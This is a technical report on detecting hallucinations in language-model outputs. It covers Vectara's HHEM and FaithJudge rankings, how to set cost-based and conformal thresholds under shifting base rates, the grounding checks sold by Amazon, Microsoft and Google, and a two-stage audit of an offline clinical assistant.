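Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* tests whether R1's reasoning causes its hallucinations. Vectara put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 for the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%, and telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. So reading or writing out reasoning does not by itself make a model add unsupported claims.

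R1's summaries suggested a different explanation. One article said only that a comedian and a rapper host the show *Weekly Idol*, but R1 called it a South Korean television show. In other summaries, R1 added that the film *Rio* is animated, or wrote "cannabis" where a police report about a "grow house" mentioned only plants. FaithBench calls details like these benign hallucinations.

To see how common they were, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles where HHEM had failed one model's summary and passed the other's, and had five people label both summaries.

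| Human label | R1's summaries | V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 4 | 31 |
| Only benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

Human reviewers found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, which supports HHEM's ranking. But 72% of R1's hallucinations were benign, compared with 37% of V3's, and the two models had almost the same number of more serious errors. Vectara warns that how it chose the pairs may have inflated the 72% figure.

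HHEM's verdicts matched the human ones on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Combined with the table, these percentages imply that R1's summary was the one that failed in 40 to 46 of the 50 pairs. At most 13 of those failures, about a third, involved an error that wasn't benign. If the same share applied to all of R1's failures, errors that weren't benign would account for four or five percentage points of its 14.3% failure rate. That is close to the judges' 3.1–4.4%, but 50 unusual pairs allow only a rough estimate.

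HHEM passed V3's summary in those same 40 to 46 pairs, but people found a hallucination in 12 to 15 of those summaries, almost a third. Models probably add information when summarizing these articles more often than most, since R1's summaries of them failed. Even so, V3's 3.9% hallucination rate looks too low if every addition counts as a hallucination.

Vectara's sample can't support its general conclusion that HHEM is better than an LLM judge. Vectara drew that conclusion because a judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human labels on only 14% of R1's summaries. But the annotators labelled 46 of R1's 50 summaries as hallucinated, so a checker that failed every summary would have scored 92%, more than HHEM. The simple judge scored so low mainly because it passed additions that the annotators had labelled benign. HHEM was right to fail them under the leaderboard's prompt, which forbids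 outside knowledge. A company choosing a model for a news digest might still prefer the judge's verdicts, which rate R1 only slightly worse than V3.

In the 2025 standings, some of the capable models with rates above 10% may be adding correct background, as R1 did. The published rate would be the same if they were inventing facts.

### FaithJudge's rates for the same models

Vectara also publishes a FaithJudge ranking, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses, 511 responses per model in all. In the July 2025 edition, Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash led 46 entries with 6.3%. Five of the models also have rates from the old HHEM ranking:

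| Model | HHEM-2.1, early 2025 | FaithJudge, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 16.1% | 24.7% |

Most of FaithJudge's rates are much higher because its sources are harder. They include the difficult FaithBench articles, and Tamber and colleagues dropped every RAGTruth source on which no model had hallucinated. The researchers also count invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise the article at all, as hallucinations.

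The models rank in the same order in both columns except for R1, which moves from second-worst to best. R1 leads GPT-4o by 31 responses out of 511, a gap too large to attribute to chance, and 27 of those 31 come from the FaithBench articles and the business descriptions. The two models are nearly level on ordinary questions, where R1 failed six times and GPT-4o failed seven.

Part of the change may be a real improvement, because FaithJudge tested a version of R1 from May 2025, four months newer than the one HHEM scored. (The Gemini and QwQ versions differ too.) The judge also passed most of FaithBench's benign summaries, so it may be more likely to pass the kind of summary R1 tends to write. The ranking includes neither the original R1 nor V3, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

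A more direct comparison uses the ten models whose summaries people labelled for FaithBench. These models form 45 pairs, and a random order would reverse about half of them. Counting every kind of hallucination, Tamber and colleagues found that the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16 pairs relative to the human ranking and FaithJudge reversed six. The comparison favours FaithJudge because it judged the same summaries that people had labelled, while the leaderboard ranked the models on a much larger set of mostly easier articles. Some of the 16 reversals may therefore reflect real differences in how the models handle easy and hard texts.

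## Choosing the threshold: costs, base rates and two tests of whether it carries over

Vectara's leaderboard applies a threshold of 0.5 to every model, so the exact value matters fairly little to the ranking. A developer who uses the verdict to withhold answers has a harder choice, because releasing a bad answer and blocking a good one rarely do equal harm.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

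Suppose a classifier gives an answer a calibrated score *s*, so that the answer has a probability *s* of being supported. Call the cost of releasing an unsupported answer C_release and the cost of blocking a supported one C_block. Releasing the answer then costs (1 − s) × C_release on average, and blocking it costs s × C_block. Releasing is cheaper when

(1 − s) × C_release < s × C_block

which rearranges to

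s > C_release / (C_release + C_block)

If a released error costs nine times as much as a blocked good answer, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The developer should block an answer that scores 0.8, even though it is probably fine, because releasing it costs 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average and blocking it costs only 0.8. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule in a more general form and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

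When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms use 0.5 implicitly because they aim to get as many verdicts right as possible, which treats every mistake alike. A developer who keeps the default makes the same assumption, which would be hard to justify for a tool that answers questions about drug doses.

The costs are easy to get wrong. Suppose a reviewer reads every blocked answer at a cost of $4, and an unsupported answer that reaches a customer costs $10. The developer pays the reviewer even when the blocked answer is unsupported, so releasing an unsupported answer costs only $6 more than blocking it. The correct inputs to the formula are therefore 6 and 4, which give a threshold of 0.6. Using 10 and 4 would give 0.71. Elkan found a similar mistake in the cost table of a published credit dataset. The table lists a cost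 for turning away a good borrower but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

The rule also fails if the score isn't a probability. If only 70% of the answers that score 0.9 are supported, releasing one costs 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 on average and blocking it costs 0.7, so a threshold of 0.9 releases answers that the developer should block. Some classifiers rank examples well but give scores too close to 0 and 1. Elkan recommends finding the threshold for these classifiers by experiment.

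Even a calibrated score can become misleading when the base rate changes. Elkan proves a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of support divided by the probability of no support):

new odds for the answer = old odds for the answer × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a collection where 10% of answers are unsupported, so the overall odds of support are 9. The developer then uses it on a harder collection where 30% are unsupported and the overall odds are 2.33. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 in the old collection but 9 × 2.33 / 9 = 2.33 in the new one, a probability of 70%. To release only answers with a 90% chance of being supported, the developer has to raise the threshold to 0.97. This correction assumes that only the base rate has changed and that unsupported answers are as hard to recognise as before, but new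 documents will often change that difficulty too.

### The same classifier at three base rates

The base rate also affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. The table shows how a classifier with 80% recall and 90% specificity would sort 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Unsupported answers that fail | Supported answers that fail | Share of fails that are right | Unsupported answers that pass | Share of passes that are unsupported |
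|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 60 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 | 0.45% |

As unsupported answers become rarer, a pass becomes more reliable and a fail less so. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer reads about seven failed answers for every real error. The check may still be worth using if a released error costs nine times as much as a blocked good answer. Per 1,000 answers, releasing everything lets through 20 errors and costs 20 × 9 = 180 units, while using the check lets through 4 errors, blocks 98 good answers and costs 4 × 9 + 98 = 134. Below a base rate of about 1.4%, releasing everything would cost less than using the check at this threshold.

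Precision measured on one set of cases therefore does not reliably predict precision on another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with a detector from a different field, applied to three datasets tied to US economic announcements. In two of them, at least 82% of the cases were of the kind the detector is meant to find, and its precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% were, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule, which was also used for the table above.

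Thresholds tuned at one base rate also perform poorly at very different ones. *HalluScan* (2026) tested six hallucination detectors on several kinds of question. The hallucination rate was 93% on the scientific questions and 2.5% on the commonsense ones. Thresholds chosen to maximize F1 where hallucinations were common reached an F1 of 82–85% on other questions of that kind, but only 6% on the commonsense questions, where failing every answer would have scored 5%.

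Most fails can be wrong. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, rechecked 50 sentences that MiniCheck had scored below 0.6 and found that most were paraphrases of the résumé. It concludes that the number of flagged sentences is an upper bound on the unsupported content. That holds only if MiniCheck misses few unsupported sentences, because the ones it misses aren't in the count.

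### Good ranking with a misplaced threshold

A detector can rank answers well and still give poor verdicts, as *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) illustrates. The paper's detector passes the source, the question and the finished answer through a language model without generating any text. It averages the model's internal states over the words of the answer, at a layer near the middle of the network. A logistic regression turns that average into a probability that the answer is unsupported, so a higher score means less support, the reverse of HHEM's. The model that processes the answer doesn't have to be the one that generated it, so the method also works on answers from models whose internals are secret.

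Rathmayr and colleagues trained the regression on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses and tested it on the 2,700 test responses, of which 34.9% are unsupported. With four different reading models, the AUROC was between 87.9% and 89.4%. They tested other detectors on the same responses, all at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for a verdict | 66.1% | 23.9% |
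| MiniCheck-FT5 | 66.3% | 57.7% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Grounding Probe with Qwen2.5-14B | 89.4% | 76.3% |
| Weighted average of the last two | 92.4% | 82.0% |

Unlike AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks responses, F1 depends on the threshold. The top two detectors rank responses equally well, but their F1 scores are far apart because Qwen almost never classified a response as unsupported. LettuceDetect ranks responses less well than the probe but has a higher F1.

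Overall, changing the probe's threshold from 0.5 would raise its F1 by at most 0.6 points. But at that threshold, F1 falls to about 40% on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, of which 9.3% and 10.2%, respectively, are unsupported.

The lower base rate alone explains much of the fall. Rathmayr and colleagues don't give the probe's recall and specificity, but a recall of 80% and a specificity of 84% would produce its overall F1 of 76%. If both stayed the same while the base rate fell to 10%, precision would drop from 73% to 36% and F1 to 49%. Other plausible combinations of recall and specificity give an F1 between 46% and 54%.

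The remaining drop is probably due to poorer ranking. The probe's AUROC is 81.1% on GPT-4's responses and 82.4% on GPT-3.5-turbo's, compared with 89.4% on all six models together. The combined figure overstates how well the probe detects unsupported responses. The weaker models' responses are unsupported up to 56% of the time, so a detector could rank many unsupported responses correctly just by recognising a weak model's writing.

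Training also affects what a score of 0.5 means. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted the training responses so that the supported and unsupported groups counted equally, so the detector's scores should be roughly right if half of all responses are unsupported. If only 10% are unsupported, the odds formula converts a score of 0.5 from such a detector to a 90% chance that the response is supported. A threshold of 0.5 then fails any response with a lower chance than that. This is too strict for a good F1, but it is the correct threshold under the cost rule when a released error costs nine times as much as a blocked good answer. A threshold with a low F1 can therefore still be right for a particular product.

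The probe's ranking carried over well to other models. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's responses from the training data and tested the probe on that model, the AUROC changed by at most about two points. The ranking carried over less well to other datasets, with an AUROC of only 64–70% on HaluEval's summaries. They conclude that anyone whose base rate differs from RAGTruth's must set a new threshold.

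Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping each checker's built-in threshold, either. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared checkers on 208 pairs of a scientific claim and a passage that people had labelled. Three of them ranked the pairs about equally well but gave very different verdicts:

| Checker | AUROC | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims that fail |
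|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, trained to check citations | 88% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 87% | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 90% | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on citations in AI-written answers about scientific papers. The checkers' failure rates ranged from about 3% to about 18% of citations, and much of that difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

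### Conformal calibration

A developer who can't estimate the cost of errors can instead decide what share of unsupported answers the classifier must catch. Conformal calibration is a way to find the threshold that meets this target.

Suppose the target is 95% and people have found 99 unsupported answers. The developer scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the threshold. Any later answer that scores at or below it fails. If the next unsupported answer is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions before, between or after theirs. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of failing. In general, with *n* labelled unsupported answers and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

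k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the classifier is. Even a useless classifier can catch 95% of the unsupported answers by failing nearly every answer. A better classifier fails fewer supported answers while catching the same share of unsupported ones.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled unsupported answers and the future ones are equally likely to have come in any order. That assumption fails if users start asking harder questions or the developer changes the language model. The labels must also be right. The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples, so a threshold set from one unlucky sample can catch fewer than 95% of unsupported answers.

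### False fails at 95% recall

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used conformal calibration to measure how many false fails come with 95% recall. One test used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and swapped in plausible wrong answers from other documents. The other used HaluEval. Sinha tested an NLI model and two simpler checks. One measures how many of the answer's words appear in the source, and the other compares embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

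On the swapped answers, the average of the three checks caught 95.8% of the hallucinations without failing a single supported answer. On HaluEval it caught 94.5% but failed every supported answer. None of the checks did better alone:

| Check on HaluEval | AUROC | Supported answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 65% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 72% | 100% |
| NLI | 81% | 100% |
| Trained combination of the three | 83% | 100% |
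| GPT-4o mini as judge | 94% | 7% |

The score distributions explain how a classifier with an AUROC of 81% can fail practically every supported answer. Supported answers had a mean NLI score of 0.93. Hallucinations had a mean of 0.415 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If all their scores were exactly 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be 0.49, so most of them must lie near 0 or 1, with very roughly four in ten near 1. The many low scores produce the good AUROC, but to catch 95% of the hallucinations, the threshold has to be above most of the high scores too. That threshold was about 0.999, and practically every supported answer scored below it.

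HHEM-2.1-Open would have a similar problem on RAGTruth's summaries, where more than half of the unsupported summaries score above 0.5. A developer who needed to catch only half of HaluEval's hallucinations could set a much lower threshold for the same NLI model and get far fewer false fails.

The HaluEval hallucinations, which Sinha calls real, are artificial like the ones made by swapping answers, because ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that such instructions leave traces in the text that a detector can pick up. Its methods scored 88–97% on benchmarks of this kind and 69–78% on a small set of falsehoods written by a person. Sinha's result on RAGTruth is better evidence about ordinary errors, because the models in that dataset hallucinated without being told to. The embedding-based checks wrongly rejected 88% of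 the supported answers there, but the sample had only 65 of these.

The judge's 7% is also not quite comparable with the other rows. GPT-4o mini returned one of two labels and no score, so Sinha couldn't set a threshold for 95% recall. Its published F1 of 91% implies it caught about 89% of the hallucinations, while its AUROC implies about 95%. The 7% comes from 100 supported answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7%. The judge is clearly better than the other checks on this dataset, but the size of its lead at equal recall is uncertain.

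Sinha concludes that developers who need reliable checks should pay for an LLM judge. The experiment doesn't rule out all small classifiers. Its only NLI model was trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs, and such models were already known to struggle with longer texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small entailment models matched or beat language models at scoring claims against a source, with far less computing. Their whole-document model was trained on longer texts, which may partly explain why their results differ from Sinha's.

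### When the guarantee breaks

Later work tested whether a threshold carries over when the labelled examples differ from the answers the classifier scores in use. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore-3B to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using questions about scientific papers, each paired with a wrong passage from the same paper. These pairs were easy to reject, with a mean score of 0.20. On claims that people had labelled as unsupported by an otherwise relevant passage, the mean score was 0.50, and the same threshold caught only 37%. Recalibrating on the harder claims restored the 90% catch rate but sent more citations to reviewers.

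Other tests found smaller but frequent failures. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a method for selecting supporting and contradicting passages missed its target by up to 12.7 percentage points on a new dataset. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which covers tasks such as question answering and data extraction, reports that thresholds carried from one dataset to another exceeded the promised error limit in 14 of 16 cases.

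Chen and colleagues studied a version that removes low-scoring claims from an answer instead of rejecting the whole answer. When they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data fixed this, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers had no claims left. An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee.

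Even a perfect classifier has to withhold some answers to lower the error rate. If 30% of answers are wrong and the developer wants at most 10% of the released ones to be wrong, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives the minimum share to withhold as (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 22%. A real classifier also withholds some correct answers, so it has to withhold more than this minimum.

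The method is more practical when a fail only sends a sentence to a reviewer. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied it to five sets of medical summaries, with GPT-5-mini scoring each sentence. They wanted no more than 15% of documents to contain an unsupported sentence that the system had not flagged. The actual share was 6–13%, and the system flagged 8–24% of all sentences, including 83–95% of the unsupported ones. The thresholds are specific to each kind of document, so a hospital would have to calibrate the system on its own examples. Most of the labels came from GPT-5, so the guarantee covers sentences GPT-5 would label unsupported. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the system flagged 88% of the sentences they had marked.

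Conformal methods can also limit other kinds of error. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2026) controls the false-fail rate, which suits a product whose users would leave if it blocked too many good answers. *CiteGuard* controls the share of passed claims that are unsupported, which matters most to someone reading them. In tests on two datasets, that share fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and 86–92% of the supported claims still passed. Because this share depends on the base rate, a developer would have to recalibrate when the base rate changes, even if the classifier's recall and specificity stayed the same.

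### How many labelled answers a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a developer should have people label a random sample of answers from the product's own traffic. The developer can then use half the sample to choose the threshold and the other half to test it, keeping all the answers about any one document in the same half. If the costs of errors are known, the developer can try every threshold on the first half and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated. If the costs aren't known, the developer can use the unsupported answers in the first half to set a conformal threshold.

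Suppose people label 2,000 answers and 10% are unsupported. Each half then contains about 100 unsupported answers and 900 supported ones. In the test half, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 unsupported answers. The standard error of that recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of 80% gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 71% to 87%. The next table uses Wilson intervals and shows how many answers people have to label for the test alone.

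| Unsupported answers in the test | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Labels needed at a 10% base rate | Labels needed at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61–91% | 250 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Estimating specificity takes fewer labels because supported answers are common. If 810 of the 900 supported answers pass, specificity is 90%, with an interval of 88% to 92%. The classifier has then passed 830 answers, of which 20, or 2.4%, are unsupported. The interval for that share is 1.6% to 3.7%, so 10,000 passed answers could include about 160 to 370 unsupported ones.

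A conformal threshold for 95% recall needs at least 19 unsupported answers, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n*. The correction in the formula also matters when the sample is small. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, Goo and colleagues found that using the uncorrected 90% point of the scores as the threshold caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the conformal threshold caught 92%. By about 200 examples, the difference had disappeared.

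With 100 unsupported answers and a target recall of 95%, the threshold is the 96th lowest score. Across samples of this size, recall averages 95%, and 95% of the samples would give a true recall between 90% and 98%. In Sinha's tests on the swapped answers, the standard deviation of recall fell from 1.8 percentage points with 300 calibration examples to 0.7 with 1,000. Strict limits on false fails also need large samples. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses language-model classifiers to decide whether to block actions. For a limit of 1%, it recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and human review of everything until they are available.

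The developer needs a new labelled sample whenever the language model, the prompt, the documents or the classifier changes. Between samples, the share of answers that fail can give an early warning at no extra cost. With the classifier in the base-rate table, 11% of answers fail when 2% are unsupported, 17% when 10% are and 31% when 30% are. A rise from 17% to 31% could mean that the answers have become worse or that the classifier has started to fail good ones, and the developer needs fresh labels to find out which.

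## Checks applied once: Amazon Bedrock's grounding filter and a clinical assistant's audit

Developers who don't want to run their own classifier can use the groundedness checks that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell as part of their cloud services.

### Amazon's two scores

Amazon Bedrock is the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models from several companies. In July 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024), AWS added a "contextual grounding check" to Bedrock's safety filters. As AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains, the check needs a source, the user's query and the answer. It returns one score for grounding and another for relevance to the query. In AWS's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks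 for the capital of Japan:

| Answer | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | High | High |
| The capital of Japan is London | Low | High |
| The capital of the UK is London | High | Low |
| It is raining outside | Low | Low |

HHEM never sees the question, so it would have no reason to fail the third answer.

The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and an answer has to reach both. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. AWS's tutorial *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance, and suggests that a customer-facing financial product may need high thresholds. A good answer can fail either check, so if each check passes 95% of good answers and their errors are independent, only about 90% pass both.

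When an answer fails, the filter either replaces it with a message the operator has written or lets it through and reports the detection. The second setting lets a developer use real answers to choose the thresholds before the filter blocks anything.

AWS offers two versions of the check. The default Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS therefore excludes conversational uses from this tier, although many RAG products are chatbots. The newer Standard tier accepts reasoning and conversation. Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, while Standard supports the same languages as Bedrock's Standard content filters, which cover up to 60 according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

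The two tiers can score the same answer differently, so AWS tells developers to retest their thresholds when they switch. Developers can also switch by accident, because a Standard-tier filter reverts to Classic if they update it and leave the tier out of the request. Any thresholds they chose for Standard then apply to Classic's scores. Users of HHEM-2.2 had the same problem when Vectara replaced that model.

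### Microsoft's corrections and Google's citations

Microsoft's service labels an answer grounded or ungrounded. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that gives only the label and a slower one that also explains which parts of the answer lack support. Developers adjust the check by choosing a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarising or answering questions).

Microsoft also offers an optional feature, labeled a preview, that corrects the answer. If a summary calls a patient Kevin and the source calls her Jane, the service changes the name to Jane. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* notes that this makes the answer match the source but doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the search had fetched another patient's file, the correction would insert the wrong name.

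One of Microsoft's examples shows how a correction can introduce a new error. A customer asks for the current interest rate and the answer is 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%," has the right number but omits the date, so it makes a claim about today's rate that the source doesn't support.

Google's service checks an answer sentence by sentence. Its support score is roughly the share of sentences that the source supports, according to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. In one example, the first sentence correctly names the director of *Titanic* and the second says that the film "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The source names Leonardo DiCaprio instead of Pitt, so the second sentence fails and the answer scores 0.54. A developer who used 0.5 as the pass mark would release it. In a longer answer,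 the same error would lower the score less.

Google's threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strong the evidence must be before the service cites a passage in support of a sentence. It is not a pass mark for the whole answer. A sentence with no citation is therefore a better warning than a slightly lower overall score, although the service exempts sentences that state no fact, such as "Here is what I found." Citations also need checking, because in another of Google's examples the passage cited for the film's release in 1997 doesn't give a release date, though this may be a slip in the documentation.

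| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Grounding and relevance scores | Verdict, with optional explanation | Support score and citations |
| Developer chooses | Two thresholds | Domain and task | Citation threshold |
| Built-in action after a failure | Block or report | Correct (preview) | None |
| Longest source | 100,000 characters | Depends on the mode | 200 passages of 10,000 characters |
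| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | Depends on the mode | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Error rates in the documentation | None | None | None |

### What outside tests found

Vectara at least publishes recall and precision for HHEM. For the three cloud services, developers have to rely on outside tests.

The pharmaceutical test by Blue Guardrails included the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services, along with the company's own detector, which came first. Seven language models answered 69 questions from healthcare professionals using documents from the European Medicines Agency, and people labelled the 483 answers. Amazon's filter had the highest accuracy of the outside tools, at 62.3%. About 45% of the answers were unsupported, so a check that passed everything would have scored about 55%. Amazon's result also benefits from a threshold that Blue Guardrails chose using the test answers themselves.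 Microsoft's service couldn't take sources longer than 55,000 characters, which excluded 39% of the answers. When Blue Guardrails tested how well the Microsoft and Google services located the unsupported text, their F1 was 22–24%.

Microsoft's check seems to err mainly by passing unsupported answers. Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software, ran it on a mix of original and altered answers. The check caught 35% of the altered answers, and 73% of the answers it flagged were altered. *Introducing HalluMix*, a summary of the test by Emery and colleagues, also describes the check as having high precision and lower recall. Developers can't fix this by raising a threshold, as they could with Amazon's filter, because Microsoft's service returns a verdict rather than a score.

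### MAM-AI: a second model sorts the failures

MAM-AI is a prototype app that answers clinical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android device. The app finds three passages in 87 guideline documents, and a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, uses them to write an answer. In *MAM-AI* (2026), Ren used a groundedness check to help choose Gemma 4 E4B over Gemma 3n, another Google model small enough for the device.

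Ren gave each model the same 2,989 questions, along with passages already known to contain good answers, so any unsupported claim came from the model and not the search component. For comparison, Ren included Qwen3.5, a model about 100 times larger than Gemma 4 E4B. Each model answered under three prompts, which gave nine sets of 2,989 answers.

Lynx-70B, the larger version of Patronus AI's detector, returned a pass or fail for every answer, with an explanation. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports an average macro-F1 of 77.3% for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 68.5% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 57.6% for HHEM. But Lynx was trained on some of the benchmarks in that average, and it scored ten points below MiniCheck on a set of news summaries.

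Ren reports that Lynx had high recall but a precision of only 36–57%, because it also marked refusals and incomplete answers as failures, though neither is a hallucination. Ren had already rejected another judge, gpt-oss-120b, for treating refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Microsoft's *RAG evaluators* makes the same distinction by scoring groundedness (the answer adds nothing beyond the source material) separately from completeness (the answer leaves out nothing important).

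GPT-5 then classified every answer that Lynx had failed by its main fault. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted towards the final rate. The table shows the results for the original prompt and for the revised one that the app now uses. It leaves out a few cases that GPT-5 labelled unclear, so Lynx's actual failure rates are slightly higher than shown.

| Model and prompt | Contradiction | Unsupported addition | Omission | Refusal | Failed by Lynx | Rate after sorting |
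|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 51 | 28 | 63 | 27 | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4, revised | 44 | 55 | 26 | 7 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 91 | 96 | 47 | 14 | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 88 | 105 | 30 | 103 | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5, original | 16 | 59 | 9 | 1 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5, revised | 21 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Sorting reverses the apparent effect of the new prompt on Gemma 4. Ren had revised the prompt because the model too often told nurses to see a doctor instead of giving them first-line treatment. Judged by Lynx alone, the model appeared more faithful after the revision, with its failure rate falling from 5.7% to 4.4%. But the drop came from omissions and refusals, which fell from 90 to 33. As the model tried to help more, its unsupported additions nearly doubled, and the sorted rate rose from 2.6% to 3.3%.

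The counts don't match the precision that Ren reports. Across the nine sets, 47% to 93% of the failures that GPT-5 sorted were contradictions or unsupported additions. Lynx was least precise on Gemma 4's answers to the original prompt, which included many omissions, and most precise on Qwen's, which included few. Its precision therefore depended heavily on how often a model left things out or declined to answer.

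Ren traced 16 of the remaining failures to guidelines that contradict each other rather than to the model. Under one guideline, a woman should repeat a dose of emergency contraception if she vomits within three hours, while another sets the limit at two hours for the same pills. If the model receives both passages, a checker can fail its answer for following either one.

Lynx and GPT-5 audited the answers after the models had written them, and the results helped Ren choose Gemma 4. No nurse's question has gone through the two checks, because a planned field study didn't take place. Neither check could run inside the app anyway, which is meant for devices with as little as 6 GB of memory. Lynx-70B needs about 35 GB even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and GPT-5 needs an internet connection.

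Ren tested whether the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages could work as a gate on the device. It separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of only 72%. The strictest cut-off discarded three-quarters of the best passages, and most of those it kept still weren't good enough. In a test with Gemma 3n, similarity was no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve the answer. Live checking is more practical on a server. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, which checks for unsupported words before an answer reaches the user and doesn't need an LLM judge.

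### What a second check can't recover

A second check on the failures removes many false fails cheaply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, the first check has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the second has 90% for both. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Design | Unsupported answers that fail | Supported answers that fail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
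| First check only | 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% |
| Second check only | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| Second check on the first one's failures | 81 | 18 | 82% | 81% |

The combination has much better precision than either check alone, and the second model checks only 270 answers instead of 1,000. The reduction was larger in Ren's audit, where GPT-5 sorted only about 1,600 of nearly 27,000 answers.

Adding the second check lowers recall. The first check passes ten unsupported answers, which never reach the second, and the second wrongly clears another nine. Even a perfect second check couldn't raise recall above 90%. The first check should therefore be strict, because the second can only correct answers that the first wrongly failed.

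To estimate what Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed in each set. For Gemma 4 with the revised prompt, this raised the estimated hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23.1%, which implies that GPT-5 rejected about ten of the 50. Lynx had passed more than 2,800 answers in that set, so each rejection in the sample represents about 57 answers. The sampling error is therefore large, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 35%.

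Ren considers these estimates unreliable because the samples were small and because GPT-5 judged the answers strictly against three passages. It therefore rejected clinically sound details that those passages did not include, and longer answers contain more such details. With the third prompt, Qwen had the lowest sorted rate of all nine sets (0.97%) but the highest estimate after sampling (96.0%). In a separate test, GPT-5 was also the strictest of five judges, accepting only 70% of the points that physicians had marked as met.

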